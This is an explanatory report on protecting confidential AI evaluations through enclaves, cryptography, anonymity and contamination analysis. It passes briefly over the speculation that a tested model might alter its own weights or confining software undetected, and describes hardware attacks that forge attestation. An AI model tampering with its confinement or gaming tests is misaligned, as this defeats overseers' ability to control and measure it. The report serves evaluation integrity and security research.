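Trask, Messing and colleagues say that the system adds less than 5% computing overhead, so a test that normally takes ten hours would take at most half an hour longer. They took this figure from a 2023 blog post by Nvidia, which sells the hardware, and did not measure it in the pilot. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also quoted a figure under 5% in 2024 without measuring it, and attributed the delays in their own test to immature software.

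An overhead of this size is plausible for one GPU, because the heavy calculations happen inside it and only the data going in and out needs extra encryption. It is less certain for a model spread over many GPUs, which constantly exchange data.

The strongest models need many GPUs, at least 50 for the 2-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. Trask, Messing and colleagues say their next milestone is clusters of machines with encrypted connections between them.

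Larger clusters may also leak more. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary information about the model. An observer might, for example, infer how the developer has divided the model between machines. The developer would bear most of this risk, so it may be less willing to put its best model in someone else's data centre.

Trask, Messing and colleagues say that the main bottleneck is now the human work of making legal agreements and reviewing code. A developer that tests several models a year with a dozen evaluators would want to do this work once, with standard software, rather than repeat it every time.

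Testing agents would add further difficulties, because an agent in a cyber test needs computers to attack, whereas the pilot's prompts were text. The evaluator could put those computers inside the enclave too, but that would add a lot of software for both sides to inspect. It could instead keep them at its own site and connect them to the enclave, but that would open a channel through which the developer's hidden code might send information out.

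Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that enclaves might even make such tests safer, because if a model tried to alter its own weights or the software confining it, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop immediately. There is some reason to doubt this, since by their own description the processor measures each layer as it loads. They also warn that an administrator with access could change the code after the enclave had sent out its signed hash. A model could presumably also change a program already in memory without being detected, unless the enclave kept repeating its measurements.

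### Attacks on enclaves

Researchers have broken enclaves many times, sometimes with software alone. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists CacheWarp (2023) as the first software attack to defeat the protection against tampering in AMD's current enclaves. In 2024, researchers published attacks on Intel's TDX and a method called HyperTheft for extracting a model's weights. In February 2025, Google reported a weakness in how AMD checks updates to its microcode, the processor's built-in low-level instructions. An attacker could exploit this weakness to load malicious microcode, which is part of the layer that evaluators can't inspect.

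Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, and evaluators can refuse machines that lack it. Physical attacks have proved harder to deal with.

In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, which exposes secrets by recording the traffic between a processor and its memory. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that hobbyists could build the equipment for less than $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. An earlier estimate for this kind of attack was around $170,000.

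Current enclaves encrypt memory traffic, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that they encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, as long as the key stays the same. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values and use them to work out secrets. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers varied the encryption each time, but they could protect only 512 MB of memory, too little for a large language model. The newer design protects up to a terabyte.

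TEE.fail can expose data inside an enclave, but its effect on attestation is probably more important for evaluators. Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from a fully updated Intel machine. With these keys, an attacker can sign a report stating that an ordinary computer is a secure enclave. They also passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from a different computer while running work on an unprotected GPU. An evaluator that received such a forgery would see the right hashes and send its questions to a machine whose owner could read them.

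Intel and AMD published advisories but said their products are not designed to resist physical attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue a fix. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update could not change how its current processors encrypt memory, so a real solution will require new chips.

The manufacturers' position is consistent with their documentation. They sell enclaves as protection against a cloud company's software and staff, and they assume that its buildings are secure. *TEE Anchor* also argues in the enclaves' favour that a machine in a guarded data centre is much harder to tamper with than one in somebody's garage.

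That only helps if the evaluator knows which machine it is dealing with. Somebody could extract the keys from one server in a garage and use them to impersonate an enclave in a data centre. Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend checking a machine's location, or accepting only particular processors known to be in a safe place. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes one way to assure users that a protected virtual machine is running in a known data centre.

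### When the developer owns the cloud

These defences assume that the owner of the data centre does not want to attack the enclave. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes a version of this assumption in which the customer does not trust the cloud company to run the software but does trust it with the hardware. In the Gemini pilots, the company that controlled the hardware was also the one that was not supposed to see the prompts.

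Physical security at Google's data centres doesn't protect an enclave from Google itself, so confirming that the enclave was in one of them would only confirm that Google could reach it. The usual argument that an attack would require collusion is also weaker here. A developer that rents machines from an independent cloud company needs that company's help to reach the hardware. Google already has the hardware, and TEE.fail shows that a physical attack on Intel's enclaves doesn't require Intel's help.

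Nothing suggests that Google did anything like this. It would have needed staff willing to install spying equipment on one of its own servers to obtain some safety prompts for an old, cheap model. As with a secret breach of a ZDR agreement, it would also have risked being exposed by a whistleblower and losing business customers. A developer would be more tempted to cheat on a famous capability test just before a major launch, but more people would also be looking for signs of cheating.

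A different host would reduce the evaluator's risk but might increase the developer's:

| Who owns the data centre? | What could its owner expose by attacking the enclave? | Who would have a motive? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The test | The developer, to improve its scores |
| The evaluator | The weights | A dishonest employee, or a foreign government working through one |
| An independent cloud company | The test and the weights | The cloud company, if it builds competing models |

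For the evaluator, the best place for the enclave is probably an independent cloud company, which is what the 2024 rehearsal used. But Google would then have to put Gemini's weights in another company's building, quite possibly that of a competitor such as Microsoft or Amazon. After TEE.fail, Google could reasonably object that $1,000 worth of equipment might be enough to steal the weights. Smaller developers that rent computers from a cloud company already take this risk, so an enclave there would add little to it.

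If the developer insists on using its own cloud, evaluators can still ask for more than AVERI got. Another organisation could verify the attestation. An inspector could choose a server at random, check it for unfamiliar devices and seal it before the test. The evaluator could then accept an attestation only from that server's processor. The inspection would add to the cost but make a physical attack much harder to carry out unnoticed. The inspection would not help with code that nobody outside Google can read.

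Evaluators could also avoid trusting the hardware by keeping their questions encrypted throughout the computation, though this is far slower. A developer that can't read the traffic can't monitor it for misuse as usual unless its classifiers also run inside the enclave.

CAISI, a government body, signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 to study evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the work will use PySyft and inform voluntary standards. Those standards could require someone other than the developer to verify the attestation, but the developer could still refuse to follow them.

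## Hiding queries with cryptography instead of trusted hardware

An evaluator who puts a test in a secure enclave still has to trust the chip company and everyone with access to the machine. If the evaluator instead encrypts the questions and keeps the only key, the developer's computers can work on them without ever holding a readable copy, so even someone who recorded the machine's memory would get only encrypted data. However, the model runs hundreds or thousands of times more slowly on encrypted questions.

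Cryptography can also protect other parts of a test, such as the answer key or the evaluator's identity:

| Technique | What it hides | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | The questions and the model's answers | The developer |
| Secure multi-party computation | The questions | The developer |
| | The weights | The evaluator |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The weights | The evaluator |
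| Hashed answer keys | The correct answers | Everyone who downloads the test |
| Blind-signed access tokens and relays | Which evaluator is asking | The developer |

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Suppose a model only multiplies two inputs by its weights, 2 and 4, and adds the results. An evaluator wants the output for the inputs 3 and 5 without revealing them. The evaluator can do this with the Paillier scheme, a form of homomorphic encryption from 1999. It uses two secret prime numbers, which have hundreds of digits in practice but can be 5 and 7 here.

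1. The evaluator multiplies the primes and tells the developer the product, 35. Both sides then keep only the remainder of each result after dividing by 35², or 1,225.
2. To encrypt a number *m*, the evaluator picks a random number *r* and computes (1 + 35*m*) × *r*^35. With *r* = 2, the input 3 becomes 683. With *r* = 3, the input 5 becomes 257.
3. The developer raises each encrypted number to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The remainder of 683² × 257⁴ is 914.
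4. The evaluator raises 914 to the power 12, which cancels the random numbers. Only someone who knows the primes can work out that 12 is the right power. The remainder is 1,121. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 35 gives 32, which is the remainder of 12 × 26 after division by 35. The evaluator undoes the multiplication by 12 and gets 26.

This is the right answer, since 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26. The method works because multiplying two encrypted numbers adds the numbers inside them:

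(1 + 35*a*)(1 + 35*b*) = 1 + 35(*a* + *b*) + 1,225*ab*

The last term is a multiple of 1,225, so it leaves no remainder. The random numbers make the same input look different each time when encrypted. Without them, the developer could encrypt every likely input and see which one matched.

The developer learns neither the inputs nor the output. The evaluator doesn't receive the weights, but in this tiny example could work them out by sending the inputs 1 and 0, then 0 and 1. Stealing billions of weights through a model's answers would be far harder, but the encryption doesn't prevent it, and the developer couldn't check the queries for signs of an attempt.

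### Why language models are harder

Paillier's scheme can't multiply two encrypted numbers. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, has to do this whenever it compares one part of an encrypted prompt with another. Most of the recent encrypted language models therefore use CKKS, a scheme that can add and multiply encrypted numbers and handle thousands at once.

CKKS allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the server has to refresh the encrypted data, an operation called bootstrapping. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) reports a setup that allowed up to 13 multiplications between bootstraps. Each bootstrap took 0.37 seconds on an H100 GPU, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

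A transformer also needs exponentials, division and square roots, which CKKS can't compute directly. The server replaces these non-linear steps with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built an encrypted version of Llama 3 8B called Themis, explain that a polynomial is accurate only within a chosen range, and that a wider range requires a higher degree. One of the hardest steps is softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1. They start with scaled-down scores, for which the exponential is easy to approximate, and then repeatedly double the scale using this identity:

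softmax(2*x*)ᵢ = softmax(*x*)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(*x*)ⱼ²

Most layers of their model need two rounds of this, and the last layer needs five. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *ROSETTA* that non-linear steps took more than 70% of the time an existing encrypted system spent generating text.

The choice of range could also affect test scores. Fan and colleagues set their ranges using ordinary text and added safety margins, but they warn that some inputs may still fall outside those ranges. A cybersecurity test full of machine code seems more likely to fall outside them than a news article. The model might then produce nonsense, which the evaluator could mistake for a lack of ability.

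The evidence on ordinary text suggests that these approximations do little harm to a model's accuracy. On eight short passages, Fan and colleagues' polynomials raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.67 to 12.79. Fan and colleagues reported no perplexity for the fully encrypted model, but it chose the expected next word in all three runs of a separate check. In *Cachemir*, by Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), a similarly approximated model scored 71.57% on a test of recognising paraphrases, against 71.32% for the original. An evaluator could ask the developer to compare the approximated and original models on public questions that resemble the private ones.

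Another difficulty is the size of the model's weights. At two bytes each, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model normally take up 16 GB, but in *Cachemir* they take up hundreds of gigabytes once the server has prepared them for use with encrypted data.

Generating text under encryption is harder than reading it, because a model produces one token at a time and needs each token to compute the next, but the server can't see which token comes next. The server can send encrypted scores for every possible token to the evaluator, who decrypts them, chooses a token and sends it back encrypted. Or the server can choose the token under encryption, which requires processing the entire vocabulary each time.

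Kanpak and Unat built a system in which the server chooses each output token, so that users can go offline. They calculate that if the user chose the tokens instead, they would have to stay online for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, and the server would save only 2.2% of its time per token. An evaluator probably wouldn't mind staying online, because a script can handle it. The developer might object to letting the evaluator choose, because the scores needed to do so reveal the same probabilities that developers have reason to withhold.

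CKKS calculations contain tiny errors, and someone who sees the exact decrypted numbers may be able to use them to recover the key. Kanpak and Unat avoid this by never returning decrypted results to the server. Likewise, an evaluator in a dispute over a score should not show the developer the raw numbers.

### Splitting secrets between computers

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result without learning more about one another's inputs than the result reveals (*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*, 2025). Many systems do this by splitting each secret number into random-looking shares.

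Suppose both sides keep only remainders after division by 100. To share the input 3, the evaluator picks a random number, such as 61, keeps it and sends the developer 42. The two shares add up to 103, which leaves a remainder of 3, but neither share alone reveals anything about the input. The developer shares its weights in the same way. To add shared numbers, each side adds its own shares without contacting the other.

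Multiplication requires communication. Say the two sides want to multiply the input *x* = 3 by the weight *w* = 2. They first need shares of two random numbers that neither side knows, such as *a* = 17 and *b* = 30, and of their product *c* = 510, which leaves 10. They then exchange enough information to reveal that *x* − *a* leaves 86 and *w* − *b* leaves 72. This gives nothing away, because *a* and *b* are random. Each side can now compute its share of the answer from the formula:

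*xw* = *c* + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*w* − *b*)*a* + (*x* − *a*)(*w* − *b*)

In this case, the right-hand side is 10 + 2,580 + 1,224 + 6,192 = 10,006, which leaves 6. Each side sees only its own share of the 6 and uses that share in the next step.

One exchange can cover a whole matrix, but the amount of data sent grows with the model's size, and the non-linear steps need many exchanges. Every multiplication also needs fresh random numbers. Some systems rely on a third party to supply them, and if that party colluded with the developer, the two could read the questions.

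Rajore and colleagues tried this approach in 2024 with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and the 5,153-item test described earlier. The evaluator and the developer each had a machine with an H100, joined by a fast 24-gigabit-per-second connection.

| | One machine without encryption | Secure multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 0.053 seconds | 12.27 seconds |
| Time for the whole test at that speed | About 4.5 minutes | About 17.6 hours |
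| Data sent for the whole test | 25.5 GB | About 199,000 GB |

Multi-party computation was about 230 times slower, while an enclave added only about 1% to the running time. Rajore and colleagues called the overhead of multi-party computation tractable, which seems fair for a short test on a fast private connection. But each test item required almost 39 GB of communication. At 1 gigabit per second, sending the data for the whole test would take about 18 days.

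The developer also has to reveal the model's architecture, because both sides need to know which calculations to perform. If the weights are split into shares, the evaluator needs enough hardware to hold and process its share of every weight. For a frontier model, this could require a large cluster of GPUs.

### What private inference costs in 2026

Homomorphic encryption has become much faster since then. In 2025, a system called THOR took about 10 minutes to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a model with only 110 million parameters. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same calculation on the same type of GPU in 24.6 seconds. It also processed 128 encrypted tokens with Llama 3 8B, which is about 70 times larger than BERT-base, in 21.6 seconds on eight newer GPUs. *TurboFHE* reports that *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) had already reached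 about 20 seconds with specially written software.

| Source | Model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama 3 8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 21.6 seconds to read 128 tokens |
| You and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama 3 8B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 seconds to read 128 tokens |
| Fan and colleagues, September 2026 | Llama 3 8B | One H100 | 366.4 seconds to read 128 tokens |
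| *Cachemir*, February 2026 | Llama 3 8B | GPU | 1.61 minutes per generated token |
| Kanpak and Unat, October 2026 | GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) | One H100 | 4,630 seconds for the prompt, then 544 seconds per generated token |

*ROSETTA* reports speeds 1.5 to 2.1 times those of *Cachemir*. If that held for Llama 3 8B on the same hardware, each token would take about 46 to 64 seconds.

Comparisons like these are rough. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examined 62 systems and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs was directly comparable. It lists 832 seconds (about 14 minutes) per token for BumbleBee, a system that combines homomorphic encryption with multi-party computation, while *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives about 8 minutes.

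Multi-party computation has made less visible progress. Das and colleagues found that the largest model run in a conventional private system has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024. SIGMA, which Rajore and colleagues also used, holds that record. Its published times exclude preparation, in which a helper supplies 255 to 419 GB of key material per query. A 200-question test would need at least 51 TB. *FuseFSS* (2026) replaces SIGMA's methods for non-linear steps but still needs new keys for each query.

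Homomorphic encryption is already fast enough to run some real tests on small models. A test with 200 short multiple-choice questions needs only one token per answer, so at 21.6 seconds per answer it would take about 72 minutes. Long instructions needn't add much time if they aren't secret, because they can be left unencrypted. Fan and colleagues report that Park and colleagues processed a 4,096-token prompt in 85 seconds on eight GPUs with only the last 128 tokens encrypted.

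Written answers take much longer. At 300 tokens each, the 200 answers would take one GPU about 67 days at *Cachemir*'s speed. At $3 per GPU per hour, that would cost about $4,800, less than many tests of frontier models cost without encryption. The evaluator could finish sooner by running different questions on different GPUs, and might save money by processing questions together. Das and colleagues put one system at 52 seconds per token when it handled 32 queries at once, compared with about 28 minutes for a single query.

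If the time grew in proportion to model size, a frontier model with 2 trillion parameters would take 6.7 hours per token, or 84 days for a 300-token answer. Running more questions in parallel wouldn't shorten the time for each answer, because each token depends on the ones before it. Extra GPUs speed up a single query, but You and colleagues got less than a fourfold speedup from using eight instead of one. Models that reason at length before answering may need thousands of tokens, and agents need even more.

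Many large models save time by using only some of their weights for each token. This is harder to do with encrypted text, since the choice of weights depends on the text and could reveal some of it. The simplest solution is to use all the weights for every token, which loses the time saved.

*Cerium* (2025), which describes another encrypted system, reports a milder version of this problem. The system could handle too few tokens to run standard language-model benchmarks on Llama 3 8B, so the evaluation used multiple-choice questions instead.

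Most of these systems, including 55 of the 62 that Das and colleagues examined, also assume that the developer is "semi-honest", meaning that it follows the procedure but may try to learn what it can from the data it receives. A developer that broke the rules of a purely homomorphic system still couldn't decrypt the questions, but it could run a different model. The evaluator can check for this by mixing in public questions, as it could with an enclave. The developer can't tell which encrypted questions are the checks, so it can't use the right model only for those. In a multi-party system, a participant that breaks the rules may also learn information it shouldn't.

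An evaluator can't adopt any of these methods alone because, as *From Models to Services* (2026) points out, they all require the provider to run the protocol. There seems to be no public case of a developer offering any of them for a frontier model.

### Proofs about a hidden model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. A developer could publish a hash of its weights, run a test, and prove that the model with those weights produced the answers. The evaluator could check the proof without seeing the weights. South and colleagues (2024) and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) proposed audits based on such proofs.

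The proof would catch a developer that secretly swapped the model, but it wouldn't keep the test private, because the developer has to run the model on the questions to produce it, normally in readable form. Bucknall and colleagues note that both proposals assume the model's owner has full visibility into the audit.

Researchers have suggested that future work could try to guarantee cryptographically that a company isn't logging an evaluator's queries, but in 2025 they knew of no one attempting it. It's hard to see how a cryptographic proof alone could do this, because it can show that the company performed a certain calculation but not that nobody copied the queries first.

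Evaluators could use zero-knowledge proofs too. Rajore and colleagues suggest that an evaluator should commit to its questions and answers before a test, much as it might publish a hash of them. An auditor would then inspect a random sample of the items. The evaluator could still show the auditor a good test and use a bad one on the model, so it would also have to give a zero-knowledge proof that the two were the same. The auditor wouldn't see the items outside the sample, and if the test used multi-party computation, the developer wouldn't see any of the items.

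### Publishing questions with hashed answers

In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed publishing a test's questions but hiding the correct answers by replacing each with its hash. Anyone can then run the test on their own computers, hash the model's answers and compare them with the published hashes. The proposal was meant for sensitive subjects such as bioterrorism, where a readable answer key could help someone cause harm.

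Hashmarks don't hide the questions, so a developer could still practise on them. They also work only for questions whose answer can be written in just one way, because the hash of "E. coli" doesn't match the hash of "Escherichia coli".

The main weakness of hashing the answers is that a developer can guess them. If a question has four possible answers, the developer can hash all four and see which one matches. For 200 questions, that takes 800 hashes, which a laptop can compute in a fraction of a second. Even if the evaluator chooses a hash function that takes a second per guess, 800 guesses would take only about 13 minutes.

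Longer answers are safer:

| Type of answer | Possible answers | Longest time to find one at a second per guess |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 4 | 4 seconds |
| One word from a large dictionary | 100,000 | About 28 hours |
| Three unrelated words from a list of 10,000 | 1 trillion | About 32,000 years |

A developer with a thousand computers could find the dictionary word in less than two minutes. Real answers are also more predictable than random words, especially for a capable model. If a model gives the right answer once in 100 attempts, its developer needs about 100 guesses on average to find it. The developer could also use the hashes to train the model, by rewarding it whenever the hash of its answer matched.

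### Hiding who is asking

A developer that can't read a query still knows which account sent it, when, and how many other queries that account has sent. Das and colleagues note that encrypted systems can also reveal prompt length and the number of tokens generated. An evaluator can hide the length of its prompts by padding them all to the same size, but the server then takes as long to process the shortest prompt as the longest.

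Encryption might even reveal which queries are tests. If evaluators were the only customers willing to wait minutes for each token, the developer could assume that every encrypted query came from an evaluator and treat it differently.

Evaluators could hide their identity with blind-signed access tokens, which work like prepaid vouchers and are unrelated to the text tokens a model reads. In a toy version, the developer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 33.

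1. The evaluator invents a serial number, 17, and a random number, 2. It disguises the serial number by computing 17 × 2³, which leaves 4.
2. It logs in to its account, pays for a voucher and sends the developer the 4.
3. The developer signs the 4 by raising it to its secret power. 4⁷ leaves 16, which it sends back.
4. The evaluator divides 16 by its random number and gets 8. This is a valid signature for 17, although the developer has seen neither number.
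5. Later, without logging in, the evaluator sends a query with the numbers 17 and 8. The developer checks that 8³ leaves 17 and that nobody has used this serial number before.

The developer knows that it sold the voucher but can't tell from its records who bought it. With real key sizes, any voucher could have come from any of the purchases.

An evaluator's network address could still identify it, so it also needs a relay, a separate company that forwards its queries. The evaluator encrypts the queries so that only the developer can read them. The relay sees the evaluator's address, but the developer sees only the relay's. If the relay and the developer compared their records, they could identify the evaluator. Apple combines blind signatures with a relay in Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models for its devices.

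Vouchers and relays add very little delay, so unlike homomorphic encryption, they are practical for the largest models. But the developer can still read the questions, and may recognise a test from those alone.

The evaluator also needs many other customers to use vouchers. If it buys 5,000 of the 10 million vouchers sold in a month, its queries could have come from any of thousands of customers, but if the developer sells only 6,000, it can make a good guess about which queries are the evaluator's. If evaluators are the only outsiders with access to an unreleased model, vouchers can at best hide which evaluator sent a query.

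Anonymity makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. The developer can't link requests from the same customer, so it may miss an attack spread over many requests. If it finds a dangerous request, it doesn't know which account to ban. It can limit the damage by making vouchers expire and capping how many each account can buy, but a thief can use a stolen voucher without being identified.

Evaluators who query anonymously would also normally lose zero data retention (ZDR), because it depends on the customer's agreement with the developer. The developer could sell vouchers that included ZDR, but an evaluator using one would be anonymous only among customers with ZDR agreements.

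The relay could keep records and identify a customer if the developer presented evidence of serious misuse. This would restore some accountability, but evaluators would have to trust the relay not to identify them without good reason. The arrangement might be acceptable for puzzles sent to a public model, but a developer would have much better grounds to refuse it for a model without safeguards, where knowing who has access is one of the main protections.

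## How much exposure of test items distorts results

A leak distorts a score only if the test items reach the developer, the developer uses them, and that use changes the model's answers. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. Test items clearly do reach developers, and controlled experiments show that training on them can change scores a great deal. There is much weaker evidence that developers have trained on evaluators' confidential queries.

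### Items that reach developers

Testing a model through its developer's API sends the developer the questions. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, tried to count the items that researchers had sent to OpenAI in a form it could train on. They reviewed papers about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from late November 2022 to early October 2023. Researchers had used ChatGPT's website in 90 of the 212 relevant papers, sending it about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets.

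The count leaves out items sent through the API, because OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on individual users' ChatGPT conversations but not on API traffic. The total number of items that reached its servers was therefore higher. However, Balloccu and colleagues may have inflated the count by assuming that researchers had sent the whole dataset unless their paper mentioned taking a sample. Only about 5.6% of the samples came from portions labelled as test or development sets. Most of the datasets were presumably public already, since the reviewers looked up their sizes mainly on the sharing platform Hugging Face.

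Some researchers also sent the correct answers, either as worked examples or so that ChatGPT could grade other responses. Use of the website fell quickly after OpenAI released the ChatGPT API in March 2023.

Even careful evaluators occasionally test models through a developer's website. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on ChatGPT's website because API requests kept timing out. The 48 problems included 20 that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI. Epoch AI did not share the solutions to those 20, and it may have used an account whose data OpenAI doesn't train on, but OpenAI's servers still received the questions.

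Developers also receive many test prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which also develops models. The team analysed 197,217 conversations that the site had sent to Cohere over six months, so at least one developer has kept and studied an outside evaluator's traffic. Those prompts came from the public and were not a confidential test.

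### Whether developers train on them

There seems to be no documented case of a developer training a commercial model on an outside evaluator's confidential test queries. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose secure enclaves partly to prevent such training, so they would have good reason to cite a case, but they describe it as a risk and cite research on public benchmarks instead.

*Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 31 open models using two public collections of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. Each collection has a training portion, which developers may use, and a test portion, which they should not.

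Xu and colleagues cut off each problem at several points and checked whether a model could produce the next five tokens exactly. They then repeated the test with paraphrased versions of the problems. In one of their examples, a model's accuracy fell from 38.47% on the original wording to 21.52% on the paraphrases, a relative drop of 44%. If the drop is much larger for a benchmark's training portion than for its test portion, the model has probably trained on the training portion.

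About half of the models may have been trained on data from the training portions of the two benchmarks. This is common and often openly acknowledged. OpenAI, for example, reported including data from both training portions when it developed GPT-4. Xu and colleagues write that their measure "does not imply cheating", so Trask, Messing and colleagues somewhat overstate the results by calling them "strong evidence" of leakage in roughly half the models.

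The evidence about test portions is thinner. The small model Qwen-1.8B correctly continued every sampled passage in 25 of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set. Perfect recall of those 25 would add at most half a percentage point to its score. But the method can miss problems that a model learned in different wording, and it can't distinguish a model trained equally on the training and test portions from one trained on neither.

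*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) has a clearer example. When given a problem from HumanEval, a public programming test, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved it and then wrote out the next four problems in order, with their reference solutions and even a typo, "examble". This is hard to explain unless the model had trained on the test. But HumanEval has been online for years, so the example is weak evidence about how developers treat private queries. OpenAI says it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, another public set of programming tasks, partly because models had trained on the solutions.

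Aiyappa and colleagues, cited by Balloccu and colleagues, reported in 2023 that after updates, ChatGPT improved on benchmarks that researchers had previously run on it. OpenAI may have trained on the researchers' test conversations, as its policy allowed, but the gains could also have come from general improvements in the updates.

Singh and colleagues think developers are probably using their Chatbot Arena data, but they infer this from how much developers stand to gain from a high ranking. The clearest documented case of training on such data is the researchers' own experiment, described below, which they ran openly for research.

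The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders rarely see what data a commercial model is trained on. Balloccu and colleagues point out that the usual checks detect only near-complete memorisation, and that some developers filter out answers that closely match their training data. To use Xu and colleagues' method on a private test, an evaluator would also have to send parts of the questions to the developer again.

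A developer can benefit from test items without training on them. Besides imitating them, it could use them to decide how much of each kind of data to include in training, as Singh and colleagues suggest. A search for memorised text would not detect this.

### What FrontierMath shows

OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark it commissioned, shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether exposure to test items distorted a result. OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, and Epoch AI relied on a verbal promise that it would not train on them. Fortune (2025) quoted Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, as saying that a set withheld from OpenAI allowed independent checks. But Epoch AI was still finalising that set when it published its fuller explanation, after OpenAI had announced a score of just over 25% for its o3 model. An OpenAI researcher denied that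 the company had used the problems to guide o3's development, and nobody has shown otherwise, but outsiders couldn't check at the time.

Epoch AI has since compared three OpenAI models on the two groups of problems, in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains FrontierMath's hardest problems.

| Model and problems | Solved when OpenAI had the solutions | Solved when Epoch AI withheld them |
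|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, in at least one of two runs | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did worse on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, whereas a model that had memorised OpenAI's copy should do better on them. If these problems and the withheld ones were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's, in either direction, would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The withheld problems may be easier, in which case the comparison could hide a modest benefit from a leak.

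On Tiers 1–3, scores were higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, as would be expected from a leak, but Epoch AI says the difference isn't statistically significant. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of these 290 problems. With only 53 in the other group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 25 percentage points, which is compatible with either no benefit or a very large one.

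Epoch AI could reduce the uncertainty by making the same comparison with other companies' models, which had no access to the solutions. If those models also scored 10 points higher on the first group, the problems in that group are probably just easier.

The benchmark's errors may offer another check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so the results in the table come from a flawed version. A model that had memorised the old answer key might repeat its wrong answers. It would be suspicious if OpenAI's models did this much more often than others.

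A model can score high on FrontierMath without its developer having special access to the problems. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 13 points on Tier 4, although only OpenAI had such access. OpenAI later announced a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra. Comparing scores on the problems OpenAI could access with scores on the held-out problems is of little use for a model that solves nearly all of both.

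### From a leak to a score

Suppose a model would get a share *p* of a test right without a leak. A share *f* of the items has leaked, and the model can recall the correct answers to a share *r* of those. Recall only helps with items that the model would otherwise get wrong, so:

Observed score = *p* + *f* × *r* × (1 − *p*)

A model with a true score of 40% would score 55% if half the items had leaked and it recalled the answers to half of those (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55). This assumes that the items it recalls are no harder or easier than the others.

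Knowing how many items leaked is not enough to correct a test score. If an evaluator observes a score of 55% and knows that half the items leaked, the true score could be anywhere from 10%, if the model recalls every leaked answer, to 55%, if it recalls none.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how recall of a test depends on the number of copies in the training data. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, including the solutions. With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models trained without the test set. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

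The largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, and one copy of the test contains about 1.4 million. Ten copies therefore made up roughly 0.2% of its training data, and 100 copies about 2%.

When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, the models' scores fell to almost zero, because the models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics.

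A single copy did leave a trace, however. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the words of the correct solutions. They modelled it with this formula, where *C* is the amount of computation used in training and *R* is the number of copies:

Loss = *E*(*R*) + *C*₀(*R*) × *C*^(−*α*(*R*))

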